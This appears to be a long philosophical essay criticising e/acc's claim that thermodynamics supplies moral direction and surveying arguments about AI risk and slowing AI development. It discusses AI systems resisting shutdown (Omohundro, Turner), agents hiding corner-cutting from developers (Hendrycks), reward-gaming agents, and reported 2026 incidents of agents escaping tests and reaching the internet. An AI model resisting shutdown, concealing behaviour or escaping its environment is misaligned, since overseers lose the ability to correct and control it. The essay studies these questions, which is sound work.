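Buterin and Verdon both worry about a large gap in AI capabilities between countries or companies. Verdon considers it the greatest risk, so he favours open-source AI and wants people to own the computers that run it. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained why a small gap might not stay small. If one AI project is 10 per cent ahead of another and both double in size every year, the leader stays 10 per cent ahead. But if each grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, then by the time the second project has grown tenfold, the first has grown a hundredfold and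 is 11 times as large. Buterin's worst case is a single discovery that lets whoever makes it find all the later improvements first.

Verdon and Buterin both worry that someone will get far ahead with AI. Verdon wants to prevent this by spreading AI as fast as possible. Buterin thinks people also have to choose what to build, because faster growth can itself widen the gap.

They differ more deeply over whether people need to remain in charge. Land expected machines to leave humanity behind and saw no reason to prevent it. Verdon hopes for a partnership between people and machines, but he also expects some machines to have no connection to people, and says he is at peace with all of these futures. Andreessen values machines because they work for people. Buterin wants people to keep choosing where technology goes, even when the market or an advanced AI system would take it in another direction.

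## Can physics tell people what to do?

Unlike Buterin, Verdon thinks physics already supplies a direction for technology, and that people do well when they follow it. Written out in steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. The universe favours systems that capture more free energy.
2. Intelligence and competitive markets capture it best.
3. People should help whatever the universe favours.
4. Therefore, people should accelerate AI.

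The first two steps are factual claims, and neither is secure. England's work shows that driven matter can reach arrangements that dissipate a lot of energy, but not that it usually does. It is also unclear whether markets capture the most energy. The Soviet Union's planned economy used more energy per unit of output than Western economies did. Economists count that as waste, but someone who cared only about energy use would count it in favor of planning.

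The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that developing AI faster leads to more energy being captured in the long run. That assumption would be false if a rushed system wrecked the civilisation that built it. Even if Verdon were right about all the facts, he would still need a reason to help bring about the outcomes that physics makes more likely.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality move without explanation from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be. If no premise of an argument contains an "ought", the conclusion normally can't contain one either. Verdon's argument meets this requirement because its third step contains a "should". But that step isn't a result in physics, and no experiment could support it.

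Some philosophers think that facts alone can imply what someone ought to do. John Searle argued in 1964 that if a man has promised to pay five dollars, it follows that he ought to pay. Even if Searle was right, his example depends on promising, a human practice with rules that people understand. The second law of thermodynamics involves no such practice, so his argument does not show that it can create obligations.

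The word "favours" can mean either "makes more likely" or "prefers", which makes the step look easier than it is. A loaded die favours six in the first sense, but that gives nobody a reason to want sixes. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon moves from the first meaning to the second within a few sentences. He says that some paths are exponentially more likely than others, and concludes that there is a direction "where the whole system wants to go".

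G. E. Moore attacked a similar step in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher of evolution, had confused "more evolved" with "better". Moore pointed out that people can always ask whether more evolved conduct is better, which would be a silly question if the two expressions meant the same thing. People can also sensibly ask whether a civilisation that captures more free energy is a better one.

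Moore's argument has a well-known weakness, which is that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. His question therefore doesn't prove that goodness differs from energy capture, but it does mean that Verdon can't settle the matter by definition. Chemists had evidence for H₂O because the formula explained how water behaves. Verdon would similarly need to show that energy capture explains people's firmest moral judgments. It explains them badly, since hardly anyone thinks a murder is less serious if the killer uses more electricity than the victim did.

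Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, rejected the idea that nature can guide morality in his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893). He observed that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do, and argued that society makes ethical progress by fighting the "cosmic process" rather than imitating it. He later compared society to a garden, which lasts only while the gardener keeps out the weeds.

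A reader's comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes the same objection with a story about a doctor. He won't treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is that the nutrients in her body should go to younger living things. A defender of e/acc could reasonably answer that people should help only the growth of life and intelligence, not everything that happens naturally. But the defender would then be choosing one natural tendency out of many, and couldn't justify that choice by saying the tendency is natural, because the others are natural too.

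In his best attempt at a reason, Verdon told Manifold that pleasure and pain are biased and noisy estimates of how likely a living thing is to persist. He would therefore aim at persistence itself, which he thinks physics can measure. This may explain how pain evolved, but it doesn't follow that pain matters only as a warning. People want an anaesthetic even for a perfectly safe operation, and dying patients want pain relief even when it won't lengthen their lives.

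### Ostwald's energetic imperative

Wilhelm Ostwald, a German who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1909, tried something very similar before the First World War. He thought that energy was the basis of everything, including culture. Since usable energy is limited and keeps turning into useless heat, he proposed an "energetic imperative" to waste no energy but put it to use. He campaigned for an international language, standard paper sizes and peace, all of which he expected to save energy.

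Ostwald and Verdon both start from the second law of thermodynamics but give nearly opposite advice. Ostwald wanted people to get each useful result with as little dissipation as possible, while Verdon's notes describe life as "more optimal" when it turns free energy into entropy faster. The second law can't settle which of them is right, because it holds whatever people do.

Ostwald also had a formula for happiness,

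G = (E + W)(E − W),

where E is the energy a person spends willingly and W is the energy the person spends unwillingly. Someone who spends five units willingly and three unwillingly scores 16. With the two amounts reversed, the score is −16, although the total energy is the same. A physicist who measured only the heat from these two people couldn't tell which one was happy. The formula gives sensible answers only because people's wishes decide which energy counts as E.

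The sociologist Max Weber wrote a long and scornful review of Ostwald's theory of culture in 1909. He accused Ostwald of judging everything else by the concepts of his own science. In one of Weber's examples, a power loom that runs on coal can use more energy for each piece of cloth than a hand loom does. By Ostwald's standard, the power loom could then be a step backwards, even though it makes cloth cheaper. The standard fails here because the energy used to make something doesn't measure what people give up to get it.

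Juan Martinez-Alier, a historian of ecological economics, later objected that Weber trusted prices too much, because the price of coal may not reflect what future generations will need. This is a good criticism of Weber, but it doesn't support Ostwald, because concern for future generations is also a value that can't be derived from measurements of energy.

Even Ostwald didn't follow his imperative very closely. He had condemned war as a waste of energy, but in October 1914 he and 92 other prominent Germans signed a manifesto defending their country's conduct of the war.

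### If it will happen anyway

If the laws of physics guarantee an ever more intelligent civilisation, there is no point in campaigning for it, because it will happen anyway. If they don't, more than one future is physically possible, and people need a reason besides physics to prefer one of them.

John Stuart Mill found a similar dilemma in the advice to follow nature. In his essay *Nature* (1874), he argued that if "nature" means everything that obeys natural laws, people can't help following it. If it means whatever happens without human interference, following it would rule out every useful invention.

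Verdon said on Manifold that progress is inevitable, but also that the world is far more steerable than people think. In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he said that physics makes a better and grander future statistically likely and that "we can make it so".

The best reply on his behalf is that an outcome can be likely without being certain, and that people can affect when and how it arrives. Karl Marx had a similar answer to the question of why anyone should work for a revolution that history would bring anyway. He wrote in the preface to *Capital* (1867) that a society can't skip the natural phases of its development but can "shorten and lessen the birth-pangs".

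But if every path leads to the same place, the destination is no reason to prefer one path to another. Verdon prefers the path that avoids unnecessary suffering, yet he said in the same Manifold interview that suffering is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics. He is right to care about suffering, but he has to choose the path using a value he has excluded from his theory.

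His slogan "accelerate or die" appeals to self-interest instead. The argument is that groups that reject new technology will lose out to groups that adopt it, so anyone who wants a place in the future should join in. This prediction isn't very reliable. The Amish severely restrict technology, and their population has been doubling about every 20 years, although they live under the protection of a technologically advanced country.

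The slogan's advice depends on what people want to preserve. A peaceful town might survive a violent century by turning to robbery, but it would lose the way of life its people valued. Verdon recognizes this difficulty. He told Manifold that a form of life that never changes becomes less and less fit, while one that changes quickly keeps less and less of the information that originally described it. That seems right, but physics doesn't determine how much change is too much.

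### Which quantity should people increase?

Even someone who wanted to help whatever the universe favours would need to know what that is. Verdon has appealed at different times to entropy, captured free energy, intelligence, growth and persistence. These don't always rise together, though they may in a thriving city.

A person who cared only about producing entropy would have almost no reason to save a forest from wildfire. A fire that burns 100,000 hectares in ten days, consuming 30 tonnes of dry wood and leaves per hectare, gives off heat at an average of about 62 gigawatts, slightly more than all the world's data centres. After the fire, the bare ground still turns sunlight into heat, as the living forest would have done for centuries, and ground blackened by fire can absorb even more sunlight than the trees did.

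Verdon can avoid this conclusion by aiming at free energy instead, but that aim is ambiguous. It could mean storing as much free energy as possible, in which case people would leave their coal in the ground, or using it up as fast as possible, in which case they would burn the coal as fast as they could. Verdon's considered view, as he explained it to Manifold, is that civilisation should capture free energy and use it to maintain itself and grow.

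Hsu, the Manifold interviewer, imagined aliens who visit our part of the galaxy and judge it by how much energy its inhabitants control and put to complicated use. Verdon agreed that this standard fairly describes what e/acc wants. Self-copying machines that feel nothing could meet it. They might cover Mercury with solar panels and use the power to repair themselves and build more machines. The aliens would give them a very high score, though nobody would be there to benefit.

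In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon argues that nobody need worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligence, because it would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage to conscious intelligence. He offers no evidence for this, and it could easily be false, since consciousness might use energy without making a machine any better at its work. By reassuring readers that the winners would be conscious, he also implies that capturing energy isn't all that matters.

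Persistence isn't all he cares about, either. He told Manifold that he would rather die than let a totalitarian world government take control with a single powerful AI. He can oppose such a government on grounds of persistence, because he expects it to stagnate and perhaps be destroyed by an asteroid. But he also said that it would be "no way to live", an objection that would hold however long the government lasted.

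### The debate with Leahy

In MLStreetTalk's three-hour debate *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, spent much of the time questioning Verdon about his values. He began by asking whether any technology should be banned. Verdon eventually agreed that one possibly should, according to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a viewer's notes on the forum LessWrong. Leahy then asked what people should do if someone discovered how to collapse the vacuum.

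Empty space may be in a "false vacuum", a state whose energy is not the lowest possible, like a particle resting in one valley with a deeper valley on the other side of a hill. If a small region of space crossed to the lower-energy state, it would become a bubble that expanded at almost the speed of light and destroyed every atom in its way. Calculations suggest that this is extraordinarily unlikely to happen during the Sun's lifetime, and nobody knows how to cause it.

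Verdon responded by asking what would happen if there were dangerous aliens. He presumably meant that a civilisation that suppresses technology may be unable to defend itself. That is a fair point about dangerous inventions in general, but it doesn't apply to this one, because a weapon that destroys its users can't defend them. A LessWrong commenter compared the example to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's analogy, in which inventing is like drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball. The black ball represents an invention that destroys any civilisation that makes it.

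About an hour later, Verdon said that e/acc was about maximising free energy, not entropy. Leahy brought up the vacuum again, asking whether e/acc supporters should therefore want to collapse it. The viewer considered this bad faith, because any goal looks absurd when taken to an extreme. Liking puppies, for example, doesn't commit anyone to letting the farms go to ruin while everybody plays with puppies.

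That is a good defence of most people, who balance many things they care about, but a weaker one of someone who says he can derive a single measure of progress from the equations of physics. The exponential in the Crooks relation also applies to outcomes that people would hate. The same commenter defended Leahy by citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people target it.

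Leahy's question refutes the view that people should dissipate as much free energy as possible, because a collapsing vacuum might well do that better than any civilisation could. It doesn't refute the view that civilisation should capture free energy to persist, since the collapse would leave nobody to capture it. So Verdon has an answer, but it depends on valuing civilisation as well as energy, which he seems to accept. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* that Verdon briefly admitted that free energy and growth were not his only final values. Mowshowitz liked this more moderate position but complained that Verdon kept switching to much bolder claims.

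Leahy and Verdon also argued about "is" and "ought". In the viewer's paraphrase, Leahy said that he valued happiness and friendship, and Verdon replied that people like friendship because they evolved to. Leahy accused him of mixing up "is" and "ought", which the viewer thought was unfair. The accusation was unfair if Verdon was only explaining where the feeling comes from. But if he meant that friendship therefore matters less than growth, the same argument counts against growth, because people's ambition and wish to expand presumably evolved too.

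Towards the end, Leahy compared developing technology to rolling dice repeatedly without removing the faces that mean ruin. The comparison shows how growth and persistence, which Verdon treats as a single aim, can conflict. Suppose each major invention doubles the size of the economy but has a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation. The expected size of the economy then rises by 98 per cent with each invention, so someone who wanted to maximise expected growth would never stop. Yet after 500 inventions, civilisation would have only a 0.7 per cent chance of still existing.

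According to the viewer, Verdon agreed that policy and institutions need work, but thought it was far too early for that. He didn't claim that people should keep going whatever happens. The viewer also thought it was too early, reasoning that people can stop when they see a real danger. Leahy asked how they would know when that time had come, and neither Verdon nor the viewer had much of an answer.

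### Weaker claims that survive better

Physics can rule out some goals, but it can't choose among the rest. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so nobody has a duty to build a perpetual motion machine or to keep energy use on Earth growing by 2 per cent a year for a thousand years. Every way of life needs a supply of free energy, so a society that wants hospitals also needs a way to power them. But an Amish farm, a modern welfare state and a swarm of machines around the Sun are all consistent with the laws of physics.

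Growth can also be valuable as a means to survival. Verdon told Manifold that a civilisation that kept accelerating could protect itself from an asteroid that would wipe out a stagnant one. He also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people cooperate far more when there is growth than when they must divide something that is shrinking. People who care only about human happiness could accept both arguments, and neither depends on thermodynamics.

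Neither argument makes speed urgent. If civilisation could last for a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million of that time. An asteroid large enough to cause a mass extinction hits Earth roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one hitting during the delay is about one in ten million. If the delay raised civilisation's chance of survival by even one in a million, the expected gain would be about nine times these two losses combined. Nuclear war and pandemics are much more likely than such an impact, so the calculation could favour speed if faster AI would greatly reduce those risks. People would then have to compare particular dangers, and appealing to the "will of the universe" wouldn't help them do that.

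Verdon could also drop the physics and hold that intelligence or consciousness is good in itself. Parts of his notes read this way, such as his argument that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe shouldn't insist on keeping it in human form. This is a coherent moral view, and its supporters can argue for it as others argue for happiness or liberty. They would have to explain why intelligence without experience is valuable, since a brilliant machine could spend all its time on something cruel or pointless.

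Consciousness is the more plausible choice, because it is hard to see how anything could matter to a being without it. But a conscious life can be miserable, so more consciousness isn't always better. Anyone who values consciousness therefore has to consider pleasure and pain, which Verdon hoped to replace with a physical measure. They would also have a strong reason to find out whether AI systems are conscious, and what their lives are like, before filling the solar system with them.

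## What the physical arguments imply about dangerous AI

Verdon expects competition to decide whether future machines are conscious, and he finds this reassuring. Others start from much the same premises, that machines will compete for energy and that those that capture more will spread, but conclude that humanity is in serious danger. Verdon and these others disagree mainly about who or what would win the competition, and thermodynamics doesn't settle that.

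### Would conscious machines win?

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* holds that unconscious "zombie" intelligence is at a disadvantage. If this is true, people could let competition continue without intervening, because the winners would at least be beings whose lives might matter.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the opposite outcome in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined people copying their minds onto computers, where they could hand parts of their thinking to standard modules that did it better. If networks of these modules were the most efficient arrangement, minds that kept doing their own thinking would lose out. The result could be a technologically advanced economy with no conscious beings to benefit from it. In a milder version, the winners are conscious but have given up play, art and humour, which use resources without helping anyone compete.

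Even a small disadvantage could have this effect. Suppose conscious and unconscious machines start in equal numbers. The unconscious ones double in each generation, while the conscious ones grow by 96 per cent because experience uses a little of their energy. After 500 generations, about one machine in 24,000 is conscious. If consciousness gave an equally small advantage, the unconscious machines would almost disappear. We can't determine which is right from England's formulas, because they contain growth rates and heat but no term for experience.

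The best evidence for Verdon's side is that evolution produced conscious animals, presumably because consciousness helped our ancestors or was a by-product of something that did. But evolution could only modify existing brains, and engineers don't have that restriction. Chess programs beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks they are conscious. Bostrom claimed only that consciousness could be outcompeted, which is enough to undermine Verdon's assurance that nobody needs to worry.

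### Can rivals keep each other in check?

Accelerationists also expect competition between AI developers to prevent any one system from taking control. In July 2026, an OpenAI employee known as roon replied to Verdon that physics allows one superior replicator to take almost all the energy.

Roon is right about the physics, since no law of thermodynamics requires competitors to share. Even Fisher's theorem, which Verdon cites in favour of variety, describes a process that uses up variety. Take again the market split equally between firms that grow by 10 per cent a year and firms that don't grow. After about 48 years, the faster firms have 99 per cent of the market, and average growth rises by only 0.01 percentage points a year because there is hardly any variety left. The process would continue only if new kinds of firm appeared.

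The history of life gives some support to both sides. All known organisms descend from one common ancestor, and any rival forms of early life seem to have left no descendants. But that ancestor's descendants split into millions of species, partly because different places and foods suit different bodies. In AI, the gap between a leader and its rivals will close if the rivals can quickly copy the leader's methods, but it will grow if the leader can keep those methods secret and use them to find better ones. Cannell's argument that better hardware takes time to build is a reason to expect a slower takeover, but not a reason to expect a balance of power.

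Even a lasting balance between AI systems might not protect people. If several logging companies compete for a forest, the trees may disappear even though no company controls it. Bostrom thought that the only remedy for harmful competition might be a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a democratic world government or even a shared, reliably enforced moral code. Verdon fears a world government with a single powerful AI more than almost anything else, so he and Bostrom disagree about whether competition protects people or endangers them.

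### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition is the threat. Natural selection needs only the three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three. Developers give agents different goals and abilities, build new models from the methods and data of old ones, and copy whatever sells. Web browsers have evolved this way. Chrome displaced Internet Explorer, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome.

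Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He imagines that some companies will tell their agents not to break the law, while less responsible ones will tell them not to get caught. An agent with the looser rule has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, a company is less likely to switch off an agent that has become part of its daily operations than one it can easily do without.

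Hendrycks also uses Fisher's theorem, but he takes it to mean that a varied population of AI systems will adapt quickly. He thinks millions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. He also argues that dependence on others restrains selfish people, whereas AI systems may eventually not need people.

An obvious objection is that people do most of the selecting. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, which are mostly gentle with people. The Price equation, the general formula for evolution that Hendrycks relies on, also allows for changes between one version and the next. Suppose half of all AI agents cut corners, and these agents each produce three copies for every two that a careful agent produces. After one round, 60 per cent cut corners, and the share keeps rising towards 100 per cent. But if developers find and retrain one in five of the corner-cutting copies in each round, the share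 settles at 40 per cent. If they retrain at least a third, it falls towards zero.

So the outcome depends on how well developers can recognise bad behaviour. In reply, Hendrycks makes the good point that an agent can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful. If developers remove only the agents they notice cutting corners, they may be left with the ones that hide it best.

His historical evidence is less convincing. He points out that people could inspect the rules of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whereas language models have abilities that surprise their developers. This shows that competition has led companies to give up transparency for performance, but not that AI systems have become more selfish.

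### Free energy for any goal

Selection takes many generations, but Steve Omohundro's argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) applies to a single capable machine. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives" unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. In his example, a robot that only plays chess would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off.

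Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, listed space, time, free energy and matter as the basic resources such a machine would try to acquire. Having more of them makes almost any goal easier to achieve, and a machine whose only goal is chess has no reason to avoid hurting people to get them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, predicts that such systems will make "every joule of energy" count towards their goals. Such a machine would rate highly by e/acc's standards even if it only played chess.

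Omohundro assumes that a capable machine will maximise expected utility, which means choosing the action with the best average result by its own standards. He argues that other agents can exploit a machine that doesn't. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle. This is a good reason for a machine to have consistent preferences, but those preferences can include letting people switch it off.

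### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of Omohundro's argument into mathematics. In a small decision tree that illustrates the idea, an agent chooses between Off and On. Off is permanent. On leads to a corridor, from which the agent must enter one of two rooms and stay there permanently. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so only the final state matters.

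There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states: Off, the left room and the right room. Off has the highest reward in two of them and one of the rooms has it in the other four, so On is the better choice for most reward functions. With 100 rooms, Off would be best in only one case in 101.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Roughly, if one branch of a tree contains a copy of every option in another branch, plus more, the larger branch is the better choice for most ways of assigning rewards. They define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 when it is off and 2/3 in the corridor, where it can pick the better of two rooms.

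Turner and colleagues also apply the theorem to a position in the video game Pac-Man, where the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of other final states by going elsewhere. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score. They conclude that an agent of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could. It keeps its options open only because most goals require something that is unavailable once it is off, whereas the particles that Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated had a built-in push towards open futures.

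The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must find the best possible policy in a world with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. It must also care about the distant future. In the small tree, an agent that cared only about the next state would be as likely to prefer Off as the corridor. "Most" here means most of the possible arrangements of the rewards, each counted equally, whereas developers choose rewards for a purpose. They could, for example, try to make Off the most rewarding state whenever someone presses the stop button.

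Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Keeping options open can even make an agent more careful. By their reasoning, a robot crossing a room would tend not to smash a vase straight away, since it can do less with a broken vase than with a whole one.

Turner later decided that focusing on optimal policies had been a serious mistake, although he still found the theorems interesting. Optimal policies may tell us little about how real agents behave, just as imagining an optimal human, who would be born knowing everything useful, tells us little about real babies.

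### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this makes a catastrophe likely. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Anyone who predicts disaster has to show that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and would care too little about the harm to stop. Showing that they would have the wrong goals isn't enough, because a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea wouldn't be a threat.

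Thorstad also describes asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the old idea that an AI would take every instruction literally. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it will do when it has tools and a score to improve.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that this idea predicts much. Often nobody can say which of two options offers more power without knowing the agent's goals. For instance, a library would give more power to a historian, while a harbour would give more to a merchant. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes roon's scenario more worrying, since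 a system that could take almost all the energy would have such a chance.

### What trained agents have done

Thorstad discusses several trained agents that pursued something other than what their developers wanted. One had to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the top of the red brick when the agent let go. It learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests in places with plenty of keys. A third learned to chop trees as quickly as possible where trees were common, then caused deforestation in new surroundings.

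The key collector gathered more of a resource than its task required, a little like Omohundro's chess robot. But keys are useful only for opening chests, while free energy helps with almost any goal, and the agent collected keys without regard to that one use. The tree-cutting agent reduced its own options, because once the trees are gone there is nothing left to harvest.

These cases prove that rewards can teach an agent something its developers didn't intend, but not that most goals lead agents to seek power. They also can't show how often agents go wrong, because a list of striking failures leaves out the agents that had a similar opportunity and did nothing unusual.

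Thorstad points out that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the kind of failure a catastrophe would require. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. That is reasonable for mistakes that come from ignorance, but less reassuring about an agent that understands what people want and pursues something else. He acknowledges that such an agent could have a reason to hide its goals.

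Turner's theorem is about most possible goals, so a few examples can't test whether real agents behave as it suggests. Researchers would have to give agents many different goals in the same environment and count how often the agents gathered extra resources or resisted being switched off.

### Would it matter if machines replaced people?

Some people think it would be acceptable, or even good, for machines to replace humanity. Hendrycks cites the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who accepts that humans won't remain "the crown of creation" because they are part of a universe moving towards greater complexity. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Google's co-founder Larry Page believed that digital life was the next step in cosmic evolution and would almost certainly turn out well if people left it free. Land goes further, and the philosopher Vincent Lê describes Land's future without humans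 as "something joyous", in a passage quoted by Science and Culture Today, which is hostile to Land's view.

Richard Sutton, another leading AI researcher, has called intelligent machines our "mind children", while acknowledging that they could displace us from existence. Most parents are glad that their children will outlive them, which makes the comparison attractive, but parents don't normally die because they had children. A person can welcome descendants of a new kind and still object to being killed by them. A gradual change over many generations, with everyone's consent, would be very different from an AI system killing everyone now alive.

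In his notes, Verdon compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that Earth was the centre of the universe. The comparison fails because that belief was a mistake about astronomy, and people can care about humanity without any mistaken belief about its place in the universe. Verdon also argues that human intelligence would never have appeared if ancestral species had all feared evolutionary forks. But a fork needn't eliminate one of the branches. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor and both still exist, although people have made chimpanzees an endangered species, so one branch can still threaten the other's survival.

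Hendrycks replies that unrestrained evolution would be bad for the machines too. Competition produces arms races that use up resources without leaving anyone better off, and selfish individuals can exploit generous ones until generosity disappears. Even someone who cared only about digital beings would therefore have a reason to restrain competition between them. Hendrycks adds that supporters of a cosmic future would at worst lose a few galaxies a year by slowing AI down, which is negligible compared with the risk of losing everything.

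Bostrom's scenario is also a problem for anyone who welcomes replacement. If the machines that win the competition feel nothing, they would be little like children, because their activity would continue with no one left to experience it.

### Hammond's sympathy and alarm

Samuel Hammond shares much of e/acc's view of the world but takes the risk of human extinction seriously. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Where Is This All Heading?* (2024), he says he is worried because of his sympathy for the movement. He sees committed accelerationists and people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe as similar, since both expect intelligence to increase explosively and recognise that this could end the human era. If feedback between technology and markets is as powerful as accelerationists believe, it could lead civilisation to an outcome nobody wanted.

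Hammond also denies that physics supplies a goal. Free energy can do useful work, but what counts as useful depends on the observer. He imagines AI systems rearranging every atom in the solar system into an intricate crystal, a highly ordered and extremely unlikely state of matter that nobody has a reason to want.

Hammond expects AI to change society the way water freezes, starting in many separate places and spreading, rather than through one overwhelmingly powerful system. The danger is that many local decisions add up to a world with little room for people, just as farming displaced hunting and gathering without anyone planning it. The analogy is useful for showing how harm could occur without anyone intending it, but Hammond takes the physics too far when he claims that networks of people follow the same statistical dynamics as matter. Nobody has measured a threshold for societies comparable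 to the freezing point of water. Freezing is also reversible, whereas Hammond expects the social changes to be irreversible.

His claim that the laws of thermodynamics don't guarantee a good outcome is better supported. Many futures are physically possible, some much better for people than others. He hopes that people acting together can still influence which one they get, but he admits nobody knows for sure how they should choose.

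## Can AI development be slowed or regulated?

Hammond hopes that people can still influence the outcome, which assumes that they can slow AI down or change its course. Verdon thinks progress is inevitable because thermodynamics drives it. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* he adds that rules suppress the variety a civilisation needs to adapt, and that a society is too complex for anyone to steer from the centre. Regulators, meanwhile, use physical quantities such as chips and electricity because these are much easier to measure than intelligence.

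### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused parts of their work several times in 2026. In July, some of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted that run on 28 August, after tightening security, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

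In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Training resumed after 11 days, on 1 October.

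Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had security incidents of its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training was running again by the end of August, though some environments were still awaiting human review. Anthropic later delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller research projects are continuing and the company may extend the delay.

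These pauses refute the claim that nobody can stop AI development even briefly, because training stopped when managers ordered it to. When companies resumed training, they did so because they had decided their safeguards were now good enough, a judgment about security that had nothing to do with free energy.

But the pauses were short, and each covered only part of one company's work. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a company that loses 11 days needs about 7 per cent more compute to make up the delay, and one that loses six weeks needs about 30 per cent more. The real losses were probably smaller, since other research went on, but a rival three months behind could still close nearly half the gap in six weeks. OpenAI also reports "great cost and delays" from its new security, and estimates that monitoring its models adds about 20 per cent to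 the computation being monitored.

Competition is the obvious reason that a pause by one company tends to be short. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter warning that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down. A report summarised by Fudan University reaches a similar conclusion. A laboratory that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer, so a useful pause would have to cover laboratories in several countries, with checks that all of them had stopped.

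*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Eleven weeks later there were still no new laws, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a slower pace but calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build it first, that it will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely. He does not give physical limits as a reason that a pause is impossible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out. He wants Amodei to state whether he would support an indefinite pause that included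 everyone who matters.

### Restraint that lasted for decades

In a 2017 passage that the Foundation for American Innovation quotes, Sam Altman wrote that "scientific advancement eventually happens if the laws of physics do not prevent it". He concluded that people probably couldn't stop humans and machines from merging. In November 2026 he and OpenAI's Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become compared with people, which would make little sense unless people could keep to them.

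A technology that is physically possible may still take a long time to arrive. Scientists produced Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and others cloned monkeys about two decades later. Nothing in physics seems to prevent cloning a person, but nobody is known to have done it. Many countries forbid human cloning, and few people want it.

Nuclear weapons are a more direct test of the idea that stored free energy will inevitably be released. The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, each a large store of free energy that a small trigger could release. Governments have avoided using nuclear weapons in war since 1945, which shows that people can maintain a barrier for generations even when crossing it would lead to a state of far lower free energy.

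Biologists' restraint in the 1970s looks more like the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Most complied, and the following year a conference in California agreed on safety rules for resuming the work. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of agreements without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme.

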